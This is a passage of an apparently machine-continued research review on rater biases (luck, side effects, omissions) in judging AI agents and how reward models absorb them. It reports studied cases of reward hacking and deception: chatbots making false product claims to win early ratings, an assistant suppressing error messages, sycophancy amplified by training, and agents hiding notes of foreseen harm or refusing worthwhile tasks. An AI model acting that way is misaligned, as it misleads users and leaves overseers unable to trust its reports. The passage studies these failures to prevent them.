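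Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, used the mine dilemma again in a larger, preregistered study, asking 1,002 American adults whether switching the train was permissible. For both the repairman and the robot, 71.1% said yes. When the story added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, the figure fell to 61.8%. The study didn't measure blame, so it can't confirm or refute the earlier difference. Komatsu and colleagues mention other American replications in which people also held robots and humans to the same norms, so the difference in blame probably doesn't come from a belief that robots should follow different rules. According to Chen and Xie, more recent work by Malle and colleagues, up to 2025, still finds that people excuse humans out of empathy but don't excuse robots in the same way.

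Judgments also depend on whether the agent can choose to do nothing. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, in which the agent had to rescue someone. Participants judged a robot more favorably for rescuing one innocent victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. People may therefore want robots to save the greater number partly because they don't want robots to stand by when they could help.

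If this carries over to the clean-up rule that deletes a folder at midnight, raters would excuse an AI agent less than a human assistant for giving no warning. But readers of the mine stories are told outright that the robot decided not to act, while raters may not notice that a warning is missing from a log.

### When the AI chooses the means

In the mine scenario, the robot has only two options and somebody else has created the danger, whereas an AI agent often receives a goal and works out how to reach it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) studied this situation with a story in which an AI makes money for a user by hacking bank accounts. The experimenters varied who chose the goal (making money) and who chose the means (hacking). Participants in the United Kingdom and the United States rated blame from 0 to 100.

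| Who decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the means | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the means | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose the goal and the means | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The AI hacks the accounts in all three versions. Participants blamed it about 26 points more when it chose the means itself, but blamed it no further when it also chose the goal. In that last version, the AI had decided to seek money in order to gain influence over society, which many safety researchers would consider far more alarming.

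Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. When the instruction was to hack, participants gave the human 87 points of blame for obeying, compared with 47 for an AI. When the instruction was only to make money, they gave the human 94 points for deciding to hack, compared with 74 for an AI. The gap fell from 40 points to 20 when the hacker chose the method. As in Zhang and colleagues' study, people judged a machine more as they would a human when it seemed to have more agency.

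People also blame other parties. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped or ignored safety tests, participants blamed the user less, but their judgments of the AI hardly changed. In another experiment, they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the means, participants blamed the tool more than the model (79 versus 70), and blame for the user dropped to 28. Many real agents also combine a model with tools, so a rater's judgment could depend on how much of the system's design the interface shows.

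Two agents might delete the same folder, one because its user asked it to free some space and the other because its user told it to delete that folder. Raters would probably blame the first agent more, and with good reason, because it chose what to delete. The difference becomes a problem if developers compare the two ratings as if they measured only the quality of the agents' actions. Carro and Lagnado's stories all end in a loss, so they can't show whether greater agency also makes blame more sensitive to luck.

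The wording of the question has a large effect here too. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* compares judgments of a robot pilot and a human pilot in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants considered the action about equally wrong whichever pilot carried it out, but they held the robot less responsible, with effect sizes from d = 0.62 in the United States to 1.22 in Germany. A form that asks only whether an action was wrong could therefore miss this difference in how people judge humans and machines.

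### Praise for machines

Most of these studies are about blame, but Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, also included praise in two experiments with 200 people each. They used real cases from Florida, where a computer program helped courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. A human or an AI advised on the decision in one experiment and made it in the other. Participants rated several kinds of responsibility for the results, such as whether the agent deserved praise for protecting a defendant's rights or blame for violating them.

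Participants assigned humans and AIs similar amounts of praise, blame, legal liability and causal responsibility. But they were more likely to say that a human had the task, authority or obligation to protect people's rights.

Autonomy seems to raise credit as well as blame. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* cites an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave more credit and more blame to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when the autonomous behavior did not help with the task. Neither study compared a good side effect with an equally bad one, so neither can show whether people praise a machine less readily than they blame it.

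### From imagined robots to real runs

In all of these stories, readers have to imagine much of the machine. Komatsu and colleagues showed some participants pictures of six robots and asked which was closest to the one they had imagined. Japanese participants chose machine-like robots more often than Americans did, and about 10% of the Americans had not imagined any particular robot. The 2016 experiments suggest that how people picture a robot can change how much they blame it. A rater who reviews an agent run has less to imagine, because the run shows what the system did and often includes its explanation. Malle and Scheutz expect people's reactions to robots to change as technology and the media change, so results from 2016 or 2021 may not apply to raters who now use AI agents at work.

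Raters also answer different questions from the participants in these experiments. A participant who thinks it absurd to blame a robot can set the blame slider to zero, but a rater who thinks so can still say whether the agent did a good job. In Komatsu and colleagues' second experiment, 18.2% of participants rejected the robot as a moral agent when explaining their ratings of blame, compared with 4.6% when explaining what was permissible. Developers could probably avoid some of this problem by asking raters whether a step was acceptable instead of how much blame the agent deserves.

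What the stories can show is that people sometimes judge the same action differently when a machine performs it. That is enough to make it risky to borrow a correction from research on human agents. Let $\delta_h$ be the size of a bias when people judge humans, and $\delta_m$ its size when they judge machines. A developer who adjusts ratings of machines by $\delta_h$ leaves an error of $\delta_m - \delta_h$. If $\delta_h$ is positive, the correction reduces the size of the error only when

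$$\delta_m > \frac{\delta_h}{2}.$$

A correction based on ratings of humans reduces the error in ratings of agents only if the bias for agents has the same sign and is more than half as large. Suppose that people rate a human's decision 10 points lower when the deleted folder had no backup, so a developer adds 10 points to every agent run that ends in such a loss. If raters mark agents down by only 4 points for bad luck, the correction turns a 4-point error against unlucky agents into a 6-point error in their favor. If raters show the inverse outcome effect and rate unlucky agents 3 points higher, the correction increases the error from 3 points to 13, because the developer should have subtracted points instead of adding them.

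The same test works for the mine experiments if we treat the whole difference between acts and omissions as bias, which is a strong assumption when the act saves four lives. A correction based on the human figures would have increased the error in four of the table's seven rows, and in two of those, for the mechanical-looking robot, it would also have had the wrong sign. To choose a correction safely, a developer would need to estimate $\delta_m$ directly, using its own raters and agent runs that differ only in the feature that should not affect ratings.

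## Ratings by people who used an agent or reviewed its work

Unlike the participants who judged robots in stories, people who work with an agent are affected by the results and partly cause them by deciding when to follow its advice. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) looked for an outcome effect among such users by reanalyzing two experiments in which people searched dangerous places with a simulated robot.

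The robot entered each place first, took readings from a camera, a microphone and a chemical sensor, and reported whether the participant needed protective gear. The participant then chose whether to follow this advice. Anyone who entered a dangerous place without the gear died in the game, but participants also had an incentive to finish quickly. The experimenters had scripted the robot's readings and mistakes, so everyone who worked with the same version of the robot got the same advice, and any differences in their results came from their own choices.

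Afterwards, participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on scales from 1 to 7. One of the benevolence statements was "The robot is concerned about my welfare." The integrity statements asked whether the robot was consistent and had good values and sound principles, but not whether it was honest. Gurney and colleagues modeled each rating as

$$\text{rating} = \beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_F F + \text{robot version},$$

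where $C$ is the share of choices the participant got right and $F$ is the share of recommendations they followed. If people judged only the robot, $\beta_C$ should be zero. The table shows how much the rating changed with each additional correct choice.

| Rating | First experiment (199 people, 24 choices) | Second experiment (159 people, 45 choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.126 | 0.100 |
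| Integrity | 0.080 | −0.016 (not significant) |
| Ability | 0.005 (not significant; only 78 people) | 0.067 |

Only the benevolence result appeared in both experiments. In the first, three more correct choices were associated with a rating about 0.4 points higher, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The evidence on ability is weak because adding participants' choices to the model did not significantly improve its predictions (p = 0.079).

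The coefficients from the second experiment also suggest which choices mattered. Someone who follows one more wrong recommendation has followed one more recommendation and made one fewer correct choice, so the predicted change in benevolence is

$$\frac{\beta_F - \beta_C}{45} = \frac{-5.21 - 4.52}{45} \approx -0.22.$$

Following one more correct recommendation raises both counts, and the predicted change is only about −0.02. Participants therefore seem to have thought the robot less caring if they had acted on its mistakes than if they had ignored them.

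This is a correlation, so other explanations are possible. People who understood the robot well may have made better choices and liked it more. In the first experiment, participants rated the robot after each of three missions, so an early opinion could have influenced later choices. Gurney and colleagues can't tell whether participants were projecting their mood onto the robot or preferred to blame it instead of themselves.

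### Credit and blame for advice

A similar pattern appears when the user's choices are not at issue. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), people evaluated an AI manager after learning whether they had been selected as best player. Those who were not selected rated the manager lower, whether or not it came with signs of competence.

Results for AI advisers fit less well with the usual tendency to blame agents for bad outcomes. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people to read about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. The participants, who did not use the system themselves, rated the responsibility of the driver and the AI from −100 to 100. When the system was active, they rated the AI 86 points more responsible if the driver avoided a crash than if the crash happened (d = 1.64). Ratings of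 the driver differed by only 3 points between the two outcomes.

Longin and colleagues connect this with the inverse outcome effect that Stuart and Kneer found for a farm robot. They also mention earlier work in which people held human advisers more responsible for good results than for bad ones. But the difference may be partly reasonable, because the system only warns the driver, who has to react, so it can help prevent a crash but doesn't cause one by failing. The researchers also collected the ratings for the two outcomes in separate stages, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

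A user of several agents also has to work out which one was at fault. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had people play a naval game with two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and the other how many should attack the enemy's. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, and each decision affected the later ones, so players could not tell from the final score which advice had been bad. The analysis covered 26 people, who each played six games.

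Players tended to score best when they sent out defenders late and a few at a time, although the defense adviser recommended sending them early and together. The timing of attacks mattered less. Yet players who kept the same defensive strategy often switched from attacking early to attacking late after a bad result, and did so less often after a good one. The difference between early and late attackers depended on the outcome (p = 0.002). Large losses also led players to choose more cautious strategies overall (p = 0.043), but there was no reliable shift when the comparison included small gains and losses.

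Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser. This goes further than their data because they inferred blame from how people played, and a player might attack later simply to keep aircraft in reserve. They asked players how much they trusted each adviser but did not analyze the answers. They also identified the best strategy from scores in these games and did not prove that it was best. The safer conclusion is that people who see only a final result may correct the wrong part of a system. A low rating for a team of agents may be just as unreliable for identifying which agent needs retraining.

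### When early ratings reward false claims

These findings might suggest that users should rate an agent before they learn how things turned out. The strongest evidence against doing so comes from Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*. They argue that people who rate a conversation as soon as it ends have to predict its consequences, and that the AI can influence the prediction. If $U$ is the value of a purchase to the user, the two kinds of rating aim at

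$$V_{\text{before}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \quad\text{and}\quad V_{\text{after}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as whether a television has the resolution the user wants. The user's beliefs after the conversation are $b$, and $P$ is a simulator's estimate of the same facts. By making the user too optimistic, a chatbot can raise $V_{\text{before}}$ but not $V_{\text{after}}$, because the simulator doesn't use what the chatbot said.

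Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. The chatbot could see a table of facts about three options, but the user had to ask for them. A large language model played the user, made a decision, and then compared pairs of conversations, either immediately or after a simulation of the result of that decision. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons per task for training. In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings made users more satisfied but left them worse off. One chatbot falsely told a customer that two televisions met a requirement for 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with simulated results correctly said that none did.

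The researchers then tested two shopping chatbots, one trained each way, with 200 people. Each person had a requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated results |
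|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. The two chatbots received almost the same first rating, but the difference in their second ratings was large (d of about 0.8). For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating had no significant correlation with true utility (p = 0.47), so a developer could learn little from it about whether the advice had helped.

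The study has two limits. A language model supplied the ratings used for training, so the human study tested the finished chatbots rather than training on human feedback. Luck also played little part in the results, because the chatbot could usually see whether a product met the requirement. A bad result generally meant that it had misled the customer or left something out.

### When an outcome is informative

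The studies by Gurney and colleagues and Liang and colleagues are compatible, because an outcome can tell one rater something new and tell another nothing. How much it should change a judgment of the agent's advice depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{bad advice, what the rater knows})}{P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{good advice, what the rater knows})}.$$

A ratio far from 1 means the outcome helps distinguish bad advice from good. If the ratio is 1, the outcome should make no difference.

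Suppose an agent tells a user that a folder is safe to delete because it has checked and found a backup, and the user can't see the log. Suppose also that agents that really checked are wrong 1% of the time, while agents that invented the check are wrong 10% of the time because one in ten folders has no backup. If the files are lost, the user has good reason to lower the rating, since that loss is ten times as likely if the agent invented the check. Had the user rated the agent before the deletion, they would have rewarded a false claim just because it sounded reassuring.

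In this example, however, outcomes expose only some of the false claims. When nothing is lost, the ratio is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, so the user learns almost nothing. Nine in ten invented checks would keep their good rating. In the shopping study, a buyer always learned whether the product met the requirement, so a false claim about it was very likely to be noticed.

Now suppose the agent tells the user that nine in ten folders have a backup, that it hasn't checked this one, and that checking would take a minute. The user tells it to delete the folder anyway. The risk is 10% and the user knows it, so the ratio is 1 whether or not the files survive. A user who rates the advice lower after losing the files makes the mistake Baron and Hershey found in judgments of surgery. The user also made the final decision, as participants did in the search missions.

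In Liang and colleagues' analysis, $V_{\text{after}}$ is an average over possible results, so good and bad luck cancel out. A user who sees only one result can't average out luck this way. Showing outcomes is therefore safest when bad results usually come from bad advice, and riskiest when good advice often ends badly.

### People who label recorded runs

People who review agent runs for research or training can usually read the log, so they know much more than a shopper does. For *AgentRewardBench*, six experts in web agents labeled 1,302 runs. They saw the user's goal and all of the agent's screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could inspect the website when the screenshots weren't enough. That access lets a reviewer independently check an agent's claim that it succeeded.

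The phrase "could lead to" in the side-effects question seems to cover risks as well as actual harm. The published accuracy figures imply that the experts flagged about 72 of the 1,106 runs in the test set. GPT-4o, a language model that answered the same question, flagged roughly 860. Perhaps GPT-4o applied "could" literally, while the experts mostly flagged effects that had happened or seemed serious. The labels aren't enough to test this explanation, because the experts never judged the same risky action both with and without harm.

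Automatic judges can also be too lenient. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human reviewers confirmed 11 cases in which an agent had committed to an action too early, and the language model judge passed all of them. Developers can't assume that such a judge has the same strengths or biases as human reviewers.

Some labeling rules limit the influence of luck. *OSReward* required annotators to fail any answer that the agent had not found or verified on the computer, even if it was correct. But its scores for successful runs depend partly on the effects of unwanted actions. A minor unwanted action gets half marks if its effects are negligible or the agent undoes them, and a clear violation with a lasting effect on the user gets zero. An agent that deletes the wrong folder could score differently depending on whether anyone can restore it.

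*CUARewardBench* also lets luck affect the labels for individual steps. A step counts as correct if success is more likely in the state after it than in the state before it:

$$p(\text{success} \mid \text{state after the step, the step}) > p(\text{success} \mid \text{state before the step}).$$

A run fails if it causes harm that someone has to put right, so the same unchecked deletion could count as correct if there is a backup and incorrect if there isn't. The rule also applies only to steps the agent took, so annotators have no step to mark when the agent should have sent a warning but didn't.

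*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, used labels that may make failures to act easier to record. Two experts could label an agent's output as safe, unsafe or a failure of capability. Incomplete actions counted as failures of capability unless they amounted to unsafe behavior. This prevents an agent from being labeled safe merely because it couldn't finish, but it doesn't test whether people excuse a harmful omission more readily than an equally harmful act. In *RealGUINoise*, annotators marked a run unsafe if any listed action or consequence occurred, even if the agent completed the task. This rule should keep them from overlooking an earlier danger because the final result was good.

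### Agreement and shared bias

Researchers usually check such labels by measuring how often people agree. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), a safety test for agents that use software tools, four people labeled each of 100 groups of related tasks. The table compares the results with those for three other sets of labels.

| Study | What people judged | People per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentRewardBench* | Success, for one agent on one benchmark | 2 | 89.3% |
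| *OSReward* | Success | 3 | 83.3% |
| *AgentBoundary* | Helpfulness, from 0 to 3 | 4 | 49.6% |
| *AgentBoundary* | Risk of the agent's use of tools, from 0 to 3 | 4 | 91.5% |
| *LPS-Bench* | Safe or unsafe | 2 | 97.2% |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Labelers agree more often by chance when one answer is much more common than the others. If two people each flagged 6.5% of runs at random, about the rate for side effects in *AgentRewardBench*, they would agree 88% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

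$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For the phone agents, the 95% interval for kappa was 0.69 to 0.85, which is well above chance. *AgentRewardBench* reports agreement only for success, so nobody can tell from it how consistently the experts judged side effects.

Agreement also depends on what people can see when they label runs. The two experts who judged phone agents could not see automatic scores or each other's answers. The three annotators in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) all saw an automatic evaluator's score and explanations with each run, which may partly explain why they agreed.

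Even independent labelers can agree and still share a bias. Let the rating that person $i$ gives to run $j$ be

$$r_{ij} = q_j + \delta L_j + e_{ij},$$

where $q_j$ is the quality of the agent's decisions, $L_j$ is 1 if the run ended badly through luck and 0 otherwise, and $e_{ij}$ is the person's own error. Two people who rate the same run differ only by their errors, because $\delta L_j$ is the same for both. If everyone takes off 10 points for bad luck, they can agree perfectly and all be wrong by 10 points.

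None of these labeling studies can measure $\delta$, because none showed people two versions of a run that differ only in luck. They also did not vary whether a foreseen side effect was good or bad, or whether the same harm came from an act or an omission. *AgentBoundary* has the closest design because it compares several versions of a task, including one with covertly malicious content, but its versions differ in what the agent faces, not in how the same action turns out.

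An experiment on luck would not need an unusually large number of ratings. With the usual standards (80% power and a 5% significance level), detecting a difference of $d = 0.4$ between two groups takes about

$$\frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.4^2} = 98$$

people per version. That is close to the size of the outcome effect on blame in Kneer and Machery's bath story. The annotators for *OSReward* gave more than 3,300 verdicts in their first round alone. Researchers could take a run in which an agent deletes a folder without checking, leave every step unchanged, and edit only the final report on whether a backup existed. Testing omission bias would be harder, because a run in which the agent deletes the folder and one in which it fails to warn the user necessarily contain different steps.

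## A model of how skewed ratings change what an agent learns

A bias that raters share affects training only if the reward model picks it up. The usual way of fitting reward models makes this likely. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, the same method that produces CoArena's leaderboard. Each run has a score $r$, and the chance that a rater prefers run A to run B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

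The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Two runs with equal scores each win half the time, a run that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 points wins 88%. The probability depends only on the difference, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

To build the reward model, developers alter a language model so that it outputs one number for each run. They then adjust it to make the following loss as small as possible across all the recorded choices:

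$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose that raters compare runs A and B many times and choose A in a share $P$ of the comparisons. The average loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = P$, which means

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The reward model therefore learns whatever gap reproduces the votes. Nothing in the loss depends on why people voted as they did.

The three biases fit into this model as extra terms in the score a rater has in mind:

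$$u = q + o + s + m.$$

Here $q$ is the run's ex ante quality and $o$ is the rater's reaction to how the run happened to end. The term $s$ is any extra weight the rater gives to bad side effects over good ones, and $m$ is any leniency toward harm that the agent allowed rather than caused. If these reactions are the same every time raters see the two runs, the fitted gap is

$$r_A - r_B = (q_A - q_B) + (o_A - o_B) + (s_A - s_B) + (m_A - m_B).$$

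A bias that applies equally to both runs cancels out. Any other bias becomes part of the reward, and the reward model can't separate it from quality.

### A careless run that wins

Suppose an agent clearing disk space can either check for backups first (a careful run) or skip the check (a careless run). Careful runs have an ex ante quality of 1.0 and careless runs 0.5. The agent loses files in 5% of careless runs and never in careful ones. Unbiased raters choose the careless run with probability $\sigma(0.5 - 1.0)$, or about 38% of the time.

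Now suppose that raters react to the outcome. When nothing goes wrong, they decide that the check would have been a waste of time and add 0.7 to the careless run. When files are lost, they subtract 2. They now choose the careless run with probability

$$0.95\,\sigma(0.2) + 0.05\,\sigma(-2.5) \approx 0.53.$$

If the reward model gives all careless runs the same score, that score is now about 0.10 above the careful run's, when it should be 0.50 below. The raters penalized harm severely, but they saw it too rarely for the penalties to outweigh the many small bonuses.

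The reversal depends on which runs get the bonus. If raters add 0.7 to every run that ends well, the careful run gets it too, and they choose the careless one only 36% of the time. To reverse the ranking, they have to reward the agent for skipping a check that turned out to be unnecessary. Baron and Hershey's participants did something similar when they gave lower ratings to people who turned down a gamble that would have won.

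The developer next trains the agent to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of a careless run over a careful one by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{careless}} - r_{\text{careful}}}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The table shows the results for an agent that starts out careless in half of its runs, with $\lambda = 0.1$. All the numbers are invented.

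| Raters' reaction to the careless run | How often they choose it | Fitted reward gap | Careless runs after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | −0.50 | 1% |
| +0.7 if harmless, −2 if harmful | 53% | +0.10 | 74% |
| +0.105 if harmless, −2 if harmful | 39% | −0.46 | 1% |
| +0.7 if harmless, −13.3 if harmful | 52% | +0.09 | 71% |
| +0.7 if harmless, and raters never see the harm | 55% | +0.20 | 88% |

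When raters are almost evenly split, training can still produce an agent that is careless most of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this amplification for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They prove that when training pushes only gently toward higher rewards, a behavior becomes more common if it earns a higher average reward than the alternative. The size of the change also depends on $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the original model shows the behavior. A biased reward therefore has little effect on an agent that is almost never careless to begin with.

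Shapira and colleagues also tested the theory. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses earned a higher reward on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more answers, the kept answer was sycophantic more often on the questions where agreement had earned the higher reward, and less often on the rest. This confirms that a tilt in the reward predicts which way behavior changes, but it doesn't show that reward models have a similar tilt for luck, side effects or omissions.

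### When luck averages out

In the table's third row, the reactions to luck average to about zero, since $0.95 \times 0.105$ is about $0.05 \times 2$. The raters choose the careless run 39% of the time, only slightly more often than unbiased raters do. Luck of this kind mostly adds noise, which more comparisons reduce.

In the fourth row, the reactions also average to zero, but the ranking still reverses. A rater who thinks a run is terrible can only vote against it once, so a penalty of 13.3 has hardly more effect on the votes than a penalty of 2. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the general problem of "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is unavailable to the reward model. It proves that reward models still rank the options correctly if hidden context adds noise that is independent, follows the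 same distribution for every option and has a reasonable shape. The example breaks this condition because luck gives the careless run a small chance of disaster and the careful run none. Comparisons tend to give too little weight to extreme values, such as rare severe harms.

Average scores don't have this problem. If raters scored the two runs instead of voting, and the scale went as low as −12.8, the careless run would correctly average 0.5. A form with a minimum score of 1 would cut off most of the penalty.

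If the reward model's input also shows whether files were lost, it can score lucky and unlucky careless runs separately. In the fourth row's case, those scores are 0.2 above and 13.8 below the careful run, which average to the correct gap of −0.5. But separate scores help only if the developer trains on the average. Suppose the agent attempts each task four times, is careless in half of its attempts on average, and the developer keeps the attempt with the highest reward. The kept run will be a lucky careless one 92% of the time. Shapira and colleagues also conclude that, under strong optimization in general, a few responses with very high rewards can matter more than the average.

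Even reactions that would average out do so only if the sample includes harmful runs. If each careless run has a 5% risk of loss, there is a 36% chance that 20 of them will include no loss. Harm can also be missing from much larger samples if developers collect runs in a test environment where nothing valuable can be lost, or if the damage appears only after the rating. In the third row, leaving out every harmful run moves the fitted gap only from −0.46 to −0.39, because the bonus for a harmless run is small. In the second row, the same omission doubles the careless run's lead.

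An agent may also hide the harm. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can suppress its own error messages. A user who sees no error can't tell whether the installation failed. If the user assumes it worked, training rewards the assistant for suppressing the messages. Lang and colleagues prove that if raters see only part of what happened and training settles on a policy worse than the best available one, the agent will look better than it is, spend effort on making a good impression, or both. The raters' only bias in this model comes from their mistaken beliefs about what they can't see. This is another reason to show raters the outcome, besides Liang and colleagues' finding that early ratings can reward false claims.

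### Why the other two biases persist

Luck varies from run to run, but a bias about side effects or omissions is tied to something the agent does, so it pushes ratings in the same direction every time. Suppose two runs are equally good, but one deletes the files and the other fails to warn the user, and raters add 0.4 to the score of the run with the omission. They prefer that run 60% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the 95% interval around the fitted gap extends about 0.4 on either side. With 10,000 comparisons, it extends only about 0.04, but the fitted gap is still close to 0.4 when the true gap is zero.

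Hiring more raters doesn't help either if they share the bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, show this with a formula. If a share $f$ of the ratings comes from people whose bias raises the chance of preferring a response by $\delta$, the overall chance rises by $f\delta$, however many raters there are. If 20% of the ratings shift by 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%, and the fitted reward gap grows from 0 to about 0.12. Shared working conditions also correlate raters' answers, so each rater adds less information. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the bias harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

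The outcome effect can persist in the same way if raters' reactions to good and bad luck don't average to zero. We don't know whether real raters' reactions do, because the experiments compared good outcomes with bad ones and rarely included ratings made without any outcome.

### What an agent would learn

The model predicts how each bias would change an agent trained for long enough on ratings with that bias. The closest thing to a test of these predictions comes from comparisons of language models before and after fine-tuning.

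If raters reward lucky shortcuts more than they punish unlucky ones, an agent should learn to skip checks that rarely matter and to accept small risks of severe loss. If they punish unlucky shortcuts more, it should become too cautious and refuse worthwhile tasks because a few end badly. Stuart and Kneer's inverse outcome effect would weaken the punishment for harm, or even turn it into a reward. A developer therefore can't predict which way an agent's behavior will shift without measuring how people react to agents.

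If raters react more strongly to harmful side effects than to helpful ones, an agent trained on their ratings would probably learn to avoid plans that have both. In the earlier example, raters took off 20 points for crashing a colleague's job and added 3 for rescuing it. If the points simply add up, a plan that rescues six jobs and crashes one scores 2 points below a plan that affects nobody. The agent would also have little reason to look for ways to help people other than the user. If raters blame an agent more when its notes show that it foresaw the harm, training could also teach it to stop writing such notes. The agent would still cause the same harm, but developers would find it harder to tell misalignment from mistakes.

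If raters excuse omissions, an agent trained on their ratings should learn to prefer letting harm happen to causing it. In an earlier example, raters took off 20 points for a harmful deletion and 11 for an equally harmful failure to warn. If penalties grow in proportion to the harm, the agent would let someone lose up to 1.8 times as much data to avoid deleting any itself. If only 40% of raters noticed the missing warning, the figure would rise to about 4.5. In practice, the agent might stop early, say nothing about problems it noticed, or leave a risky decision to a default setting. In some of the mine experiments, however, people blamed a robot more for doing nothing. Raters who reacted that way would train an agent to intervene too readily.

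### Lessons that agents write for themselves

Luck can also skew what an agent learns even when no humans rate it. Some agents write down a lesson after each run and read it before later ones. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether chance affects these lessons, using 11 language models and 256 invented tasks. Each task had two tools, one with a much better record. In a scripted previous run, an agent used the better tool, which either worked or failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, the run's result and the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run.

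After a chance failure, models that read the lesson from it chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note. Some of this switching may be reasonable, because a recent failure can indicate that a tool has broken. But a smaller effect of about 4 percentage points remained on tasks whose records included a statement that failures were independent, where switching was clearly a mistake. The effect also varied widely across the 11 models. Six let the chance failure affect their later choices, while for the other five the effect was close to zero or at least below 10 points.

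The study also tested lessons from runs in which an agent had used the worse tool. The gap between how often models chose that tool again after a lucky success and after a failure was only about 0.2 percentage points larger when they read the matching lesson than when they read the irrelevant note. Nakayashiki treats this as a limit on the size of that one difference, not as evidence that lessons from lucky successes are harmless. Lucky successes cause most of the harm in the worked example, but a reward model has only the votes, while Nakayashiki's models also had a reliable record of both tools.

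When Nakayashiki added a note telling the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, the rate of worse choices after a chance failure fell to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% when the model received one instruction for both success and failure and could answer that nothing needed to change.

### Auditing the raters

AI developers know that human ratings can be biased, but these three biases have received little attention. Shah and colleagues' 2025 report on safety at Google DeepMind lists biases that could affect raters: primacy and recency effects (giving extra weight to what comes first or last), egocentric bias, self-enhancement bias, acquiescence bias (a tendency to agree), risk aversion and myopia. It also discusses a preference for longer answers. The outcome effect, the side-effect effect and omission bias are not on the list. The report says the list isn't exhaustive and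 that new biases may become relevant as rating gets harder. It suggests either avoiding situations in which people are badly biased or correcting their ratings with a model of how they judge.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for a different bias. They suspect that raters who work under stress, or who read a lot of distressing material, come to prefer responses that validate the user's feelings immediately and unconditionally. They make five predictions. Raters' preference for such responses should grow with their exposure to distressing material. Models that learned the preference should show it most when users write about trauma or loneliness, and models trained by raters under different conditions should differ most on those topics. The affected models should also offer more validation relative to practical advice, and refuse less often when a request is on the border between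 emotional support and a safety risk.

The audit would give a model 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. It would collect at least five responses to each and measure features such as how early validation appears. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned a pilot but report no results. The pilot would compare three training stages of Tülu 3, an open language model. A positive result would show only that the measurements detect differences in style. It couldn't link those differences to stressed workers, partly because another language model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for Tülu 3's training. Testing whether exposure changes raters' preferences requires records that only AI companies and their contractors have.

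An audit for the outcome effect could be simpler because it would need no information about the raters. A developer could have the reward model score runs edited to be identical except for the ending, the same kind that would test human raters, and compare the scores.

### Giving doubtful votes less weight

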